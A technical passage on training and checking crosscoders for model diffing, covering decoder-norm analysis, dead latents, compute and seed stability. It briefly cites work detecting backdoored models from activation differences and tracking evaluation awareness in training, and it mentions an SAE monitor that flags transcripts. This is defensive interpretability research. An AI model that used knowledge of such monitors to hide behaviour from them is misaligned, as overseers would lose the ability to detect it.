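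The relative decoder norms support this reading. In one ablation, Kassem and colleagues report a most extreme value of 52.5, presumably a percentage, and call it comparable to their other runs. A share of 0.525 means that the fine-tuned model's vector is only about 11% longer than the original model's. A cut-off of 0.9 would have excluded it. The highest value in their control run on two identical models was 0.506, so the gap between a finding and noise is small. An uncorrected 10% difference in scale would nearly close that gap.

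In the same ablation, the typical cosine similarity between a latent's two decoder vectors was only about 0.2. Ranking latents by decoder length alone ignores this difference in direction. A natural alternative is to rank them by $\|d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\|$ times the latent's typical activation, which measures how much each latent contributes to the predicted difference.

Kassem and colleagues did not remove the delta loss, the models' own replies or the reserved latents one at a time, so most of the gain behind the perfect score could come from one of these. Their reported false-positive rate of 0% is really a miss rate, because they count a false positive when a method finds no working latent for a model. In most cases, only the top-ranked of the three candidates had a systematic effect, so many of the candidates were false alarms by the usual definition.

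The design can also leave much of the dictionary dead.

| Fine-tune | Delta: dead, FVE | BatchTopK, k = 200: dead, FVE | Designated shared: dead, FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extreme sports | 8.1%, 80.5% | 16.1%, 79.3% | 17.2%, 80.1% |
| Qwen, extreme sports | 22.4%, 80.1% | 13.0%, 79.7% | 23.2%, 80.1% |
| Qwen, cat preference | 64.2%, 76.2% | 8.3%, 79.3% | 9.5%, 80.1% |
| Llama, abortion vote | 56.0%, 72.3% | 56.8%, 69.5% | 53.3%, 73.0% |

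The Delta-Crosscoder had the fewest dead latents for Llama's extreme-sports model but by far the most for the cat-preference model. The false-fact models had high rates of dead latents with every crosscoder design, so the delta loss is not the cause there.

A crosscoder may not be necessary for a narrow fine-tune. Kassem and colleagues compared their crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens, which reads the difference between the models' activations directly and lets an AI agent question the models. A grader model scored how well each method revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods did about equally well on three of the four kinds of fine-tune, and the lens did better on the fourth, a preference for cats.

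### Tied crosscoders

A standard crosscoder may need separate exclusive latents for a concept that the two models use on different tokens. A tied crosscoder avoids this by giving each pair of decoder vectors three activations, one for both models together and one for each model alone:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{both}} + f_i^{\text{b}}\right) d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{both}} + f_i^{\text{c}}\right) d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

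The sparsity penalty charges extra for the activations that belong to one model:

$$\lambda \sum_i \left[ f_i^{\text{both}}\left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right) + \eta \left(f_i^{\text{b}} \|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + f_i^{\text{c}} \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right)\right]$$

The factor $\eta$ has to be above 1. Otherwise, using the two separate activations would incur no greater penalty than using the joint one, and training would not push the crosscoder to represent what the models share.

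In the earlier example, both models represent a concept of strength 4 on 60 tokens, the chat model alone represents it on 20, and the base model alone on another 20. With $\eta = 2$ and decoder vectors of length 1, the correct description has a penalty of 60 × 8 + 2 × (20 × 4 + 20 × 4) = 800, in units of $\lambda$. Using only the separate activations would give a penalty of 2 × (80 × 4 + 80 × 4) = 1,280. The crosscoder can therefore represent the whole concept with one pair of decoder vectors, and we can see how the concept's use changed by counting how often each activation fires. In this example, the chat-only activation fires a third as often as the joint one.

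This ratio helps determine whether a chat concept is new or just active in new contexts, a question other crosscoders leave open. In a trial on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version with $\eta = 2$, one refusal concept had a ratio of about 0.2. The same decoder pair responded to refusals in ordinary web text when only the base model used it, which suggests that the chat model built on an existing concept.

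The trial found no concept that was entirely new to the chat model, but the penalty makes such concepts hard to find. With $\lambda = 4$, the L1 penalty shrinks a contribution of length 5 to 3 if both models have it. If only one model has it, the penalty is doubled and the contribution shrinks to 1, while any contribution of length 4 or less shrinks to zero. The ratios therefore probably understate how much is new. A BatchTopK version might avoid this, but no one seems to have published a test of it.

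A tied crosscoder needs three encoders instead of one, so it has twice as many weights as a standard crosscoder with the same number of decoder pairs. The evidence for tied crosscoders comes mostly from reading examples by hand, without Latent Scaling or a comparison across seeds. aranguri's *Tied Crosscoder* includes a trained crosscoder and training code adapted from the replication code.

### Selecting active latents separately for each model

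The simplest way to remove BatchTopK's preference for shared latents is to let each model choose its own. Minder and colleagues tried this by scoring latent $j$ separately for each model $m$:

$$v_j^m(t) = f_j(t)\, \|d_j^m\|$$

Each model then keeps its own highest-scoring activations.

As the section on sparsity described, this gave more chat-only latents but no more chat-specific ones. The way the budgets are counted may explain this. A shared latent uses one place in the base model's budget and one in the chat model's, and so does a pair of base-only and chat-only latents for the same concept. Splitting a concept therefore uses no extra budget, just as it adds nothing to the L1 penalty with summed lengths, so standard BatchTopK remains the better choice.

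### Choosing by the kind of comparison

For broad chat tuning, an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder is the best starting point, because few of its chat-only latents proved false in Minder and colleagues' tests. No comparable figures are available for the designs that reserve capacity. If the exclusive latents fire far more often than the shared ones or mix several meanings, tying 4% to 10% of the dictionary is a modest next step. A tied crosscoder is more useful for studying where a particular chat behavior came from. Sparse autoencoders trained on the activation difference are an alternative to crosscoders, and *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that they found many more chat-specific latents.

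The Delta-Crosscoder has the strongest results for narrow fine-tuning. Before implementing its loss, it makes sense to add replies from both models to the training text of an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder, because this is easy and may account for some of the improvement. It is best to choose candidate latents by rank rather than by a cut-off of 0.9. A control run on two copies of the original model shows how far latents deviate from 0.5 by chance.

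In an audit, missing a change may be far worse than raising a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as having to check one latent, then any candidate with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of revealing an important change is worth checking. Auditors can find more candidates with the least effort by applying Latent Scaling further down the ranking of an existing crosscoder. A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder with small exclusive groups can then add candidates that the ordinary crosscoder missed, if the auditors have time to filter out the mirror features.

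Training with several random seeds and pooling the candidate latents also helps. If each run has a two-thirds chance of finding a latent, as with some of Jiralerspong and Bricken's, three independent runs will all miss it about 4% of the time.

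## Dead latents, initialisation and compute in larger models

A dead latent takes up as much memory as a working one. Dead latents made up 5% of the dictionary in one published crosscoder and 64% in another, so the settings that prevent dead latents can matter as much as the nominal width. These settings matter most in large dictionaries, where repeating a failed run also takes a lot of compute.

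### How latents die

BatchTopK sets every activation below the batch's cut-off to zero. A latent with zero activation on a token has no effect on that token's reconstruction, so neither its encoder nor its decoder gets a gradient from that token. If it stays below the cut-off on every token, its weights never change. Under an L1 penalty, a latent only needs a positive encoder output to get a gradient, but under BatchTopK its activation must also be among the largest in the batch.

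Many latents can be dead from the first step. Activations on different tokens have a lot in common, so a latent whose random starting direction points away from the common part almost never scores highly, while one that matches it scores highly on almost every token.

The table gives a rough idea of how strong this effect could be. It estimates how often an untrained latent would reach the cut-off, assuming that half of each activation's squared length comes from a component common to all tokens and the other half varies at random.

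| Latent's starting alignment with the common component | 73,728 latents, k = 100 | 73,728 latents, k = 1,000 | 1 million latents, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above average | 1 token in 80 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,800 |
| average | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 14 million |
| 1 standard deviation below average | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 5 billion |

About a sixth of the latents start below the bottom row, and half start below the middle one. With the usual window of 10 million tokens, roughly a sixth of the dictionary in the first column and more than half in the last would be dead from the start. Real training changes the scores within a few steps, so these figures aren't predictions of the final share of dead latents, but they show why a wider dictionary at the same k is riskier. Subtracting each model's mean activation before training would remove the common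 component and give all the latents in the first column the same starting rate, about 1 token in 737.

This calculation does not depend on the length of the activation vector. Dead latents are more likely with a larger model mainly because researchers use a wider dictionary for it. Raising k in proportion to the dictionary's width should cancel the effect. Even so, Minder and colleagues needed an extra remedy for Llama 3.1 8B that they had not used for the smaller models. They don't report what happened without it.

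### Reported shares of dead latents

In two studies, crosscoders that trained well had about 5–8% dead latents, which is a reasonable target. The L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B had 7.8% after the first pass through the data. Jiralerspong and Bricken had 5.6% in an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 131,072 latents, and 5.0% in the version with reserved groups.

The crosscoders for the narrow fine-tunes that Kassem and colleagues studied had far more dead latents, although their dictionaries were much smaller. Across all their designs, between 7.6% and 64.3% of latents were dead. The table shows their ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders.

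| Fine-tune | Latents | Dead, k = 200 | Dead, k = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extreme sports | 20,480 | 16.1% | 33.5% |
| Llama, risky finance | 20,480 | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Llama, bad medical advice | 20,480 | 15.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen, extreme sports | 17,920 | 13.0% | 64.3% |
| Qwen, cat preference | 17,920 | 8.3% | 57.8% |
| Gemma, word game | 17,920 | 20.4% | 12.0% |
| Llama, cake baking | 10,240 | 57.1% | 54.0% |
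| Llama, abortion vote | 10,240 | 56.8% | 53.6% |

Dictionary width cannot explain these figures, since the narrowest dictionaries did worst at k = 200. Model size doesn't explain them either. Kassem and colleagues describe the two false-fact models as having 8 billion parameters, but a dictionary of 10,240 latents at their expansion factor of 5 implies activation vectors of length 2,048, as in Llama 3.2 1B. The smallest model therefore probably had the most dead latents.

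Doubling k made the dead-latent problem worse in five of the eight cases, even though it lowers the cut-off and so should help. One possible reason is that a larger k lets a limited set of latents fire on a large share of tokens and account for most of the reconstruction, which leaves little error for the rest to reduce. The Qwen extreme-sports run is consistent with this. At k = 200, the average live latent fired on 1 token in 78. At k = 400, only 6,386 latents were alive and the average one fired on 1 token in 16, often enough that it is unlikely to represent anything narrow.

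It helps to look at the whole distribution of firing rates as well as the share of dead latents. If many latents are dead and the rest fire very often, raising k further is probably the wrong response.

### The starting length of the decoder vectors

Minder and colleagues recommend tuning the initial decoder norm for each run, and the published values differ by a factor of 20.

| Crosscoder | Sparsity objective | Starting norm |
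|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues | L1 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B, replication | L1 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Minder and colleagues | BatchTopK | 0.3 |
| Pairs of 8B to 20B models, Jiralerspong and Bricken | BatchTopK | 0.4 |
| Narrow fine-tunes, Kassem and colleagues | BatchTopK | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues | BatchTopK | 1.0 |

Most of the spread makes sense once we estimate how long the very first reconstruction is. Minder and colleagues start each decoder as the transpose of the encoder, so a latent writes in the same direction that it reads, and they give both models the same weights. All four of a latent's vectors are then $s\,u_j$, where $u_j$ is a random direction of length 1 and $s$ is the starting norm. If the two models' activations are nearly equal, the first reconstruction is about

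$$\hat{x} \approx 2s^2 \sum_{j\ \text{active}} (u_j \cdot x)\, u_j$$

The part of this that points along $x$ is $x$ multiplied by $2s^2 \sum \cos^2\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle between $u_j$ and $x$.

In an untrained L1 crosscoder, about half the latents (36,864) are active. Their average squared cosine is 1/2,304, so the multiple is $32s^2$. BatchTopK keeps only the 100 best-aligned latents, whose squared cosines are about 11 times the average, so the multiple is roughly $0.94s^2$.

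| Run | Active latents at the start | Multiple at norm $s$ | Norm used | Starting multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, L1 | 36,864 | $32s^2$ | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 100 | $0.94s^2$ | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BatchTopK | 1,000 | $3.75s^2$ | 0.3 | 0.34 |

The last row assumes an expansion factor of 32, as for Gemma. In all three runs, the initial reconstruction is at most as long as the activation. With a norm of 1.0, it would have been 32 times too long for the L1 crosscoder and nearly four times too long for the Llama crosscoder. Minder and colleagues don't explain why they lowered the norm for Llama, but starting from k = 1,000 instead of 100 would be a good reason.

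The estimate treats directions as random and ignores the penalty and the common component, so it is only good for finding the right range. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, instead search before training for the decoder norm that gives the lowest loss at initialization, which needs only a few batches and no weight updates. By the same rough estimate, such a search would give about 0.6 for the Gemma BatchTopK run and 0.4 for the Llama run. These are somewhat below the values that give the right length, because random latents also add error at right angles to $x$.

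### Transposed decoders and equal weights

The transpose matters because a latent with unrelated encoder and decoder vectors would initially add noise to the reconstruction. Training would reduce this noise by making the latent smaller or less active, which makes it more likely to die before it learns a useful feature.

Initialising the crosscoder with the same weights for both models suits a base model and its fine-tune, because the two models represent most concepts in the same directions. Every latent then starts with a relative decoder norm of 0.5 and a cosine similarity of 1 between its two decoder vectors, so a latent can become exclusive to one model only through training. This initialisation is impossible for models whose activation vectors have different dimensions.

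A latent that never gets a gradient keeps its starting weights, so it looks like a perfectly shared latent. If half the dictionary is dead, the peak at 0.5 in the histogram could consist largely of latents that learned nothing. Minder and colleagues exclude from their analyses latents that barely activate on held-out text. It makes sense to do the same before counting shared latents or comparing decoder directions.

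### Lowering k gradually

For Llama 3.1 8B, Minder and colleagues started with k = 1,000 and lowered it to 200 over 5,000 steps. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the same schedule, with a linear decrease, and said they did so to let latents form before the full sparsity constraint applied.

In the earlier calculation for a dictionary of 73,728 latents, raising k from 100 to 1,000 makes a poorly aligned latent fire on 1 token in 54,000 instead of 1 in 13 million. At 4,096 tokens per batch, it gets a gradient every 13 steps instead of every 3,000. By the time k reaches its final value, most latents should have had a chance to align with something useful.

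Jiralerspong and Bricken used 2,048 pairs per step, so their 5,000-step schedule covered 10.2 million pairs. They count a latent as dead only after 10 million tokens without activity, so the schedule ends at about the point when the next remedy, which acts on dead latents, can start to have an effect. Someone who trains with larger batches could use fewer steps but should probably keep the schedule at around 10 million tokens.

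An L1 crosscoder has no k, but raising its sparsity penalty slowly has a similar effect to lowering k. For its L1-type SAEs on GPT-4, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* increased the penalty coefficient over the first 5% of training instead of restarting dead latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken's 5,000-step increase also took up 5% of their run.

None of these groups reports results for the same crosscoder trained with and without a gradual start, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The schedule adds little compute to a run, so it is worth using for crosscoders with more than roughly 100,000 latents.

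### The auxiliary loss

Once a latent is dead, only a separate training signal can reach it. The standard method comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which calls it AuxK:

1. Compute the reconstruction errors $\varepsilon^{\text{base}}$ and $\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}$ that the active latents leave.
2. Among the dead latents only, select the $k_{\text{aux}}$ with the strongest response.
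3. Use those latents to predict the two errors, giving $\hat\varepsilon^{\text{base}}$ and $\hat\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}$.
4. Add the squared error of that prediction to the loss, with a small coefficient $\alpha$.

The total loss for the two models is

$$L = L_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\left(\|\varepsilon^{\text{base}} - \hat\varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} - \hat\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}\|^2\right)$$

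A dead latent gets a gradient that trains it to reconstruct what the live latents miss. When its score is high enough to pass the ordinary cut-off, it becomes active again.

The auxiliary loss coefficient is 1/32 or 0.03 in all three groups' crosscoders. Its exact value may matter little, because the Adam optimizer rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients. A latent whose only gradient comes from the auxiliary loss would therefore move at about the same speed with a coefficient of 0.03 as with 0.1. Jiralerspong and Bricken put the extra computation at about 10%. They also set the auxiliary loss to zero on the rare steps when it produced an invalid number.

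The text of their paper sets $k_{\text{aux}}$ to 512, but the table of settings for GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model lists 1,744. The larger number is exactly half the average length of the two models' activation vectors, (4,096 + 2,880)/4, so the code probably calculates it from those lengths. The same rule would give 1,152 for Gemma 2 2B, where Minder and colleagues describe 512 as typical.

The other detail is how to choose the dead latents in step 2. The printed formula applies their encoder vectors to the reconstruction error, but according to the text, the calculation reuses the encoder outputs from the main loss, which are computed from the activations. Using the error seems to suit the goal better, though it requires another multiplication by the encoder weights. Before reusing the code, it is worth checking which version it contains.

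*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that, in its original setting, the method removed almost all dead latents by the end of training. In *SynthSAEBench*, however, BatchTopK SAEs trained on synthetic data had more dead latents at an L0 of 15 than at higher values, even with the auxiliary loss. Because those latents still fired occasionally, the paper suggests that training may have settled into a poor solution. A crosscoder with an unusually small k may have the same trouble, in which case raising k is a better remedy than strengthening the auxiliary loss.

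Kassem and colleagues also used the auxiliary loss in all their crosscoders, but some still ended with more than half their latents dead, so the share of dead latents needs to be checked during training. A share that is already high after the first 10 million tokens suggests a bad starting norm or a k that fell too fast. If the share starts low and keeps climbing, the learning rate or the balance between width and k is a more likely cause.

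### Latents that die in only one model

Ge and colleagues had to deal with a different kind of dead latent. They trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of the same model from different points in pre-training, and wanted to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive at some of the snapshots. Their latents use JumpReLU, with a threshold $t_j$ for each latent, but the test for whether a latent is active also includes the decoder length for snapshot $m$:

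$$f_j^m = z_j \ \text{ if } \ z_j \|d_j^m\| > t_j, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $z_j$ is the encoder output, which all snapshots share. A latent with a short decoder vector at one snapshot is active there only when $z_j$ is very large. According to Ge and colleagues, this keeps the latent from dying completely and improves the crosscoder's performance.

The rule is a poor fit for comparing a base model with its fine-tune, because a latent absent from a snapshot keeps a small decoder vector there instead of one of length zero. This does little harm when the aim is to follow a concept's growth over 32 snapshots, but in a comparison of two models it would blur the distinction between chat-only and shared latents. A reviewer is looking for latents whose base decoder vector shrinks to zero, provided the concept really is absent from the base model.

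### Weights and memory

A crosscoder for two models has an encoder and a decoder for each. Each of these four matrices has one row for every latent and one column for every number in the activation vector. With $D$ latents and activation length $d$, the number of weights is

$$N = 4Dd$$

plus a negligible number of offsets. If the expansion factor $E = D/d$ stays fixed, this equals $4Ed^2$, so doubling the activation length quadruples the crosscoder.

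Training with Adam in 32-bit precision takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, with 4 bytes each for the weight, its gradient and Adam's two running averages. The table applies this figure to four settings. The first two match published runs, and the other two are extrapolations to a model with activation vectors of length 8,192.

| Activation length | Latents | Weights | Memory for weights, gradients and Adam | Disk space for 100M activation pairs |
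|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 (Gemma 2 2B) | 73,728 | 0.68 billion | 11 GB | 0.9 TB |
| 4,096 (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B) | 131,072 | 2.1 billion | 34 GB | 1.6 TB |
| 8,192 | 262,144 | 8.6 billion | 137 GB | 3.3 TB |
| 8,192 | 1 million | 33 billion | 524 GB | 3.3 TB |

The batch also takes up memory. With 2,048 pairs and 131,072 latents, the encoder produces 268 million outputs per step. One copy of these outputs takes about half a gigabyte at 16-bit precision, and training usually keeps several. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 16-bit arithmetic for part of the computation, as did Kassem and colleagues. Both teams also used gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them.

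The crosscoder in the second row fits on one 80 GB GPU, the hardware Jiralerspong and Bricken used. With 20 GB left free for the batch, the widest dictionary that fits has about 407,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, 229,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 114,000 for an activation length of 8,192. The expansion factor in the last case is only 14. The 33-billion-weight crosscoder would need at least seven 80 GB GPUs before it processed any data.

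### Storing activations or generating them during training

The disk figures in the table assume 16-bit numbers, with two vectors per pair:

$$\text{bytes} = \text{pairs} \times 2d \times 2$$

Storing them as 32-bit numbers would double the space for little benefit.

Saving the activations means running both language models only once. Minder and colleagues needed 8 hours on an H100 to collect the activations of each model, or 16 hours for a pair, and 10 hours on an older A100 to train each crosscoder. A sweep of seven crosscoders would therefore need 16 hours of collection with saved activations, compared with 112 hours if they were generated again for every run, or more if each run goes through the text twice. Saving the activations also ensures that every run uses the same data.

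Generating activations during training, as the replication code does, requires little disk space and allows a practically unlimited supply of fresh text. But both language models then have to be in memory. For a pair of 8-billion-parameter models, the weights take about 32 GB at 16-bit precision, and the crosscoder and its optimizer take another 34 GB. That leaves only about 14 GB of an 80 GB GPU for the batch and the shuffling buffer, so it is safer to put the language models on a second GPU. A crosscoder at a middle layer uses only the lower half of each model, so discarding the upper blocks roughly halves the memory and computation the language models require.

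Saving the activations is better for any work with several runs, unless the layer or the text is still undecided. For a single run on billions of tokens, generating them during training becomes more attractive because the files would be very large.

### What published runs took

Minder and colleagues estimate that reproducing all their experiments takes about 180 hours on H100 GPUs. Their itemized estimates add up as follows for one pair of models the size of Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B, with one L1 and one BatchTopK crosscoder.

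| Step | GPU-hours for two crosscoders |
|---|---|
| Collecting activations | 16 |
| Training | 20 (A100) |
| Fitting the Latent Scaling coefficients | 12 |
| Measuring the effect on predictions | 12 |
| Collecting the strongest activating examples | 12 |
| Total | 72 |

Half of the total goes to analysis after training. Minder and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 8B needs 150% to 200% more compute time, which would make 180 to 216 hours for the same steps. The overall figure of 180 hours therefore probably either leaves out the 8B model or includes fewer of the steps for it.

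At the 8B scale, Jiralerspong and Bricken collected activations on three H100s for about 24 hours per pair of models and trained each crosscoder on one H100 for another 24 hours. In total, their two pairs and five crosscoders took about 264 H100-hours. They also made around 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment to label and interpret latents. At 2,000 tokens per query, that would be a billion tokens, so the labeling could easily cost more than the GPUs. Labeling only the latents that might be exclusive to one model would avoid most of the labeling cost.

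Both budgets exclude preliminary and failed runs, so someone new to crosscoders will probably need several times the published amount to train a good one.

### Making training cheaper

Faster arithmetic may help less than expected. An ordinary training step involves five large matrix multiplications, one for the encoder's output, one for the decoder's output and three for the gradients. For the 8B crosscoder, these come to about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations over the run, or $3 \times 10^{18}$ with checkpointing. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would finish them in about two hours. The run took 24 hours, so most of the time apparently went to other things, such as loading data, selecting the top activations or updating the weights. Timing each part of a training step is worth doing before paying for more GPUs.

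Where multiplication is the bottleneck, sparse kernels can help. These GPU routines skip latents with zero activation. With k = 200 and 131,072 latents, only 0.15% of the dictionary is active on a typical token, but ordinary code multiplies by all of it. Lindsey and colleagues note that the sparse kernels from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* greatly reduce the decoder's compute. Only computing the encoder's output involves every latent, so in principle four of the five multiplications almost disappear and the arithmetic falls to about a fifth. The reduction would be smaller in practice because sparse operations use a GPU less efficiently. The auxiliary loss would also take up a larger share of the compute, since it involves decoding up to 512 or 1,744 dead latents per token, compared with 200 live ones.

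A crosscoder too large for one GPU has to be split across several. Ge and colleagues split theirs by snapshot. For Pythia-6.9B, their largest model, they trained a crosscoder with 32,768 latents on 800 million tokens. It reads 32 snapshots, so it has 8.6 billion weights, four times as many as the crosscoder for two 8B models. Each process reads the activations for only some of the snapshots from disk and handles those snapshots' encoders and decoders. The processes add up their encoder outputs to get the shared latent activations.

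With two models, this method allows a split into only two parts. It also requires the processes to exchange one number per latent for every token. Splitting the dictionary by latents is usually better for two models. Each GPU holds a slice of the dictionary, reads both models' activations and computes a partial reconstruction, and the GPUs sum these partial reconstructions.

| Crosscoder, 2,048 tokens per step | Numbers to add up when splitting by model or snapshot | Numbers to add up when splitting by latents |
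|---|---|---|
| Two 8B models, 131,072 latents | 268 million | 17 million |
| 32 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B, 32,768 latents | 67 million | 268 million |

Because of this reversal, a method that suited Ge and colleagues would be a poor choice for a wide two-model dictionary. With BatchTopK, splitting by latents requires a common cut-off across GPUs, because letting each GPU keep its own top activations would change which latents stay active.

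### Crosscoders on production models

Developers have published few details about crosscoders on the models they deploy. Since the Claude 3 Sonnet run of 2024, system cards, the reports released with new models, have mentioned related work. Jiralerspong and Bricken write that Anthropic used model diffing for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card to follow how awareness of being evaluated emerged during training. The Claude Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, has a section on white-box model diffing, which compares models using their internals. Model diffing includes methods other than crosscoders, so neither mention is evidence that Anthropic trained a crosscoder on these models.

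Monitoring a single model takes less compute with an ordinary SAE than with a crosscoder, because the SAE has half as many weights at the same width and doesn't require running a second model. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a pipeline that flags training transcripts on which SAE latents are unusually active. One of the latents, for guilt and shame over wrongdoing, is numbered 96697, so the dictionary probably has at least that many latents.

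The largest published two-model runs with known compute budgets used models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, so estimates for larger models are extrapolations. Suppose we want a crosscoder with 1 million latents for a model with an activation length of 8,192, and we want each latent to get as much training as in the 8B run. That run used 205 million pairs and k = 200, so the average latent activated about 312,000 times. With the same k, 1 million latents would need 1.6 billion pairs, which would take 51 TB to store.

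The larger crosscoder has 15 times as many weights and would process 7.6 times as many pairs, so training it would take about 116 times as much arithmetic. At the same low hardware utilisation as the 8B run, that would take around 2,800 H100-hours. With efficient code it might take a few hundred. Running two large language models on 1.6 billion tokens would require a lot of compute in either case. These figures assume that a k of 200 is still suitable and that the share of dead latents stays low, and no published run tests either assumption at this scale.

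A crosscoder for a large model need not be so wide. At an activation length of 8,192, the expansion factor of 5 that Kassem and colleagues used for narrow fine-tunes would give 40,960 latents and 1.3 billion weights, which take about 21 GB of memory to train. The crosscoder would then fit on one GPU, and most of the compute would go to running the language models.

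## Checking a trained crosscoder

A crosscoder can reconstruct both models' activations well and still give a misleading list of the differences between the models. It makes sense to start with the checks that take minutes, because running the later ones on a crosscoder that fails these would waste GPU time.

### Reconstruction, sparsity and dead latents

The first figure to compute is the fraction of variance explained (FVE) for each model on held-out text. A clear gap between the models usually suggests that their activations differ in scale. A held-out FVE well below the training FVE suggests that the crosscoder was trained on too little text. Minder and colleagues saw no such drop with their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, which explained 86.2% of the base model's variance on training text and 88.1% on held-out text.

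Neither figure shows how well the crosscoder reconstructs the difference between the models. To measure that directly, let $\Delta_t = x_t^{\text{chat}} - x_t^{\text{base}}$ be the difference on token $t$ and $\hat\Delta_t = \hat{x}_t^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_t^{\text{base}}$ the crosscoder's version of it:

$$\text{FVE}_\Delta = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|\Delta_t - \hat\Delta_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|\Delta_t - \bar\Delta\|^2}$$

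The fraction of variance explained (FVE) for the difference between the two models' activations can be very low even when the FVE for each model is high. Suppose the difference has 5% as much variance as either model's activations, and the crosscoder leaves 13% of each model's variance unexplained. If the two reconstruction errors were uncorrelated, the error in the difference would have 26% as much variance as either model's activations, about five times the variance of the difference. The errors would need a correlation of about 0.9 for the crosscoder to explain even half of the difference's variance. A 5% share is realistic for a narrow fine-tune. In the backdoored models of *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, the difference accounted for between 0.6% and 5.3% of the variance, depending on the layer.

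For a BatchTopK crosscoder, L0 has to be measured with the fixed threshold that replaces the batch rule after training. If L0 is far from k, the threshold is wrong for the text. The code may have averaged the threshold over all of training, including the early steps when k was still falling from 1,000. Re-estimating the threshold on a few hundred batches fixes this without retraining.

A share of dead latents well above the 5–8% seen in good published runs suggests that the starting norm was poorly chosen or that k fell too fast.

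### Decoder norms, firing rates and Latent Scaling

In the histogram of relative decoder norms, a main peak away from 0.5 suggests that the two models' activations differ in scale. A separate peak of thousands of chat-only latents is likely an effect of an L1 penalty.

Firing rates are worth comparing with chat-template tokens excluded. Chat-only latents that still fire much more often than shared ones may each combine several concepts.

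Latent Scaling then tests whether each candidate is really absent from the base model. A high reconstruction ratio points to latent decoupling, and a high error ratio points to complete shrinkage. Latent Scaling is the best choice if there is time for only one check beyond the basic figures.

### Repeating the run with other seeds

A latent can pass all these tests and still not appear when the crosscoder is retrained with a different seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents appeared across different seeds. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

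Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in the seed. For a latent with decoder vector $d_j$, they counted the share of the $N$ other runs that had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction:

$$\hat{p}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_i \cos\left(d_j, d_i^{(k)}\right) \geq 0.7\right]$$

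The average was about 0.75, but most latents recurred in either almost every run or almost none. The unstable latents mattered much less to the reconstruction. They fired less than half as often as the stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable latents still barely changed the explained variance, while removing the stable ones reduced it substantially.

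The natural way to check whether a crosscoder latent recurs across training runs is to compare chat decoder vectors and accept a match only if the matching latent also passes Latent Scaling. Few people can do 95 extra runs, and two give only a rough answer. A latent with a 75% chance of recurring in each run will be missing from both 1 time in 16.

A missing match also does not prove that a latent is noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs span much the same region of activation space but divide it differently. One can check this for a chat-only latent by measuring the share of its vector's squared length that lies in the span of the other run's chat-only vectors. With 134 such vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would have a share of about 6%. A much higher share means that the other run's latents cover the same region but divide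 it differently. Such latents are better interpreted as a group than one by one.

### Automated interpretability scores

With thousands of candidate latents, most researchers have a language model describe each one and then test the description. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's version, Claude Opus 4.1 reads a description and 20 passages, of which ten are the latent's strongest examples and ten are random. The detection score is the share of passages that the model sorts correctly. They count a latent as interpretable if it scores 0.8 or above.

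Sixteen correct answers out of 20 is a fairly loose standard. A judge that guessed would reach it about once in 170 attempts, so it would pass roughly 770 latents in a dictionary of 131,072. A single score is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.09 for a latent whose true accuracy is 0.8. The average score is not much use for choosing between designs. It was 87.8% for both an ordinary crosscoder and one with reserved groups, although the second had clearly better exclusive latents.

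Minder and colleagues made the test harder in two ways, so their scores can't be compared with those from the easier version. They drew the positive examples from the weak, middle and strong thirds of a latent's activations, which can reveal a second meaning that appears only when the latent is weakly active. For the negative examples, they looked for passages on similar subjects, so that a description such as "cooking" no longer passes just because the negative examples are about an unrelated subject such as football.

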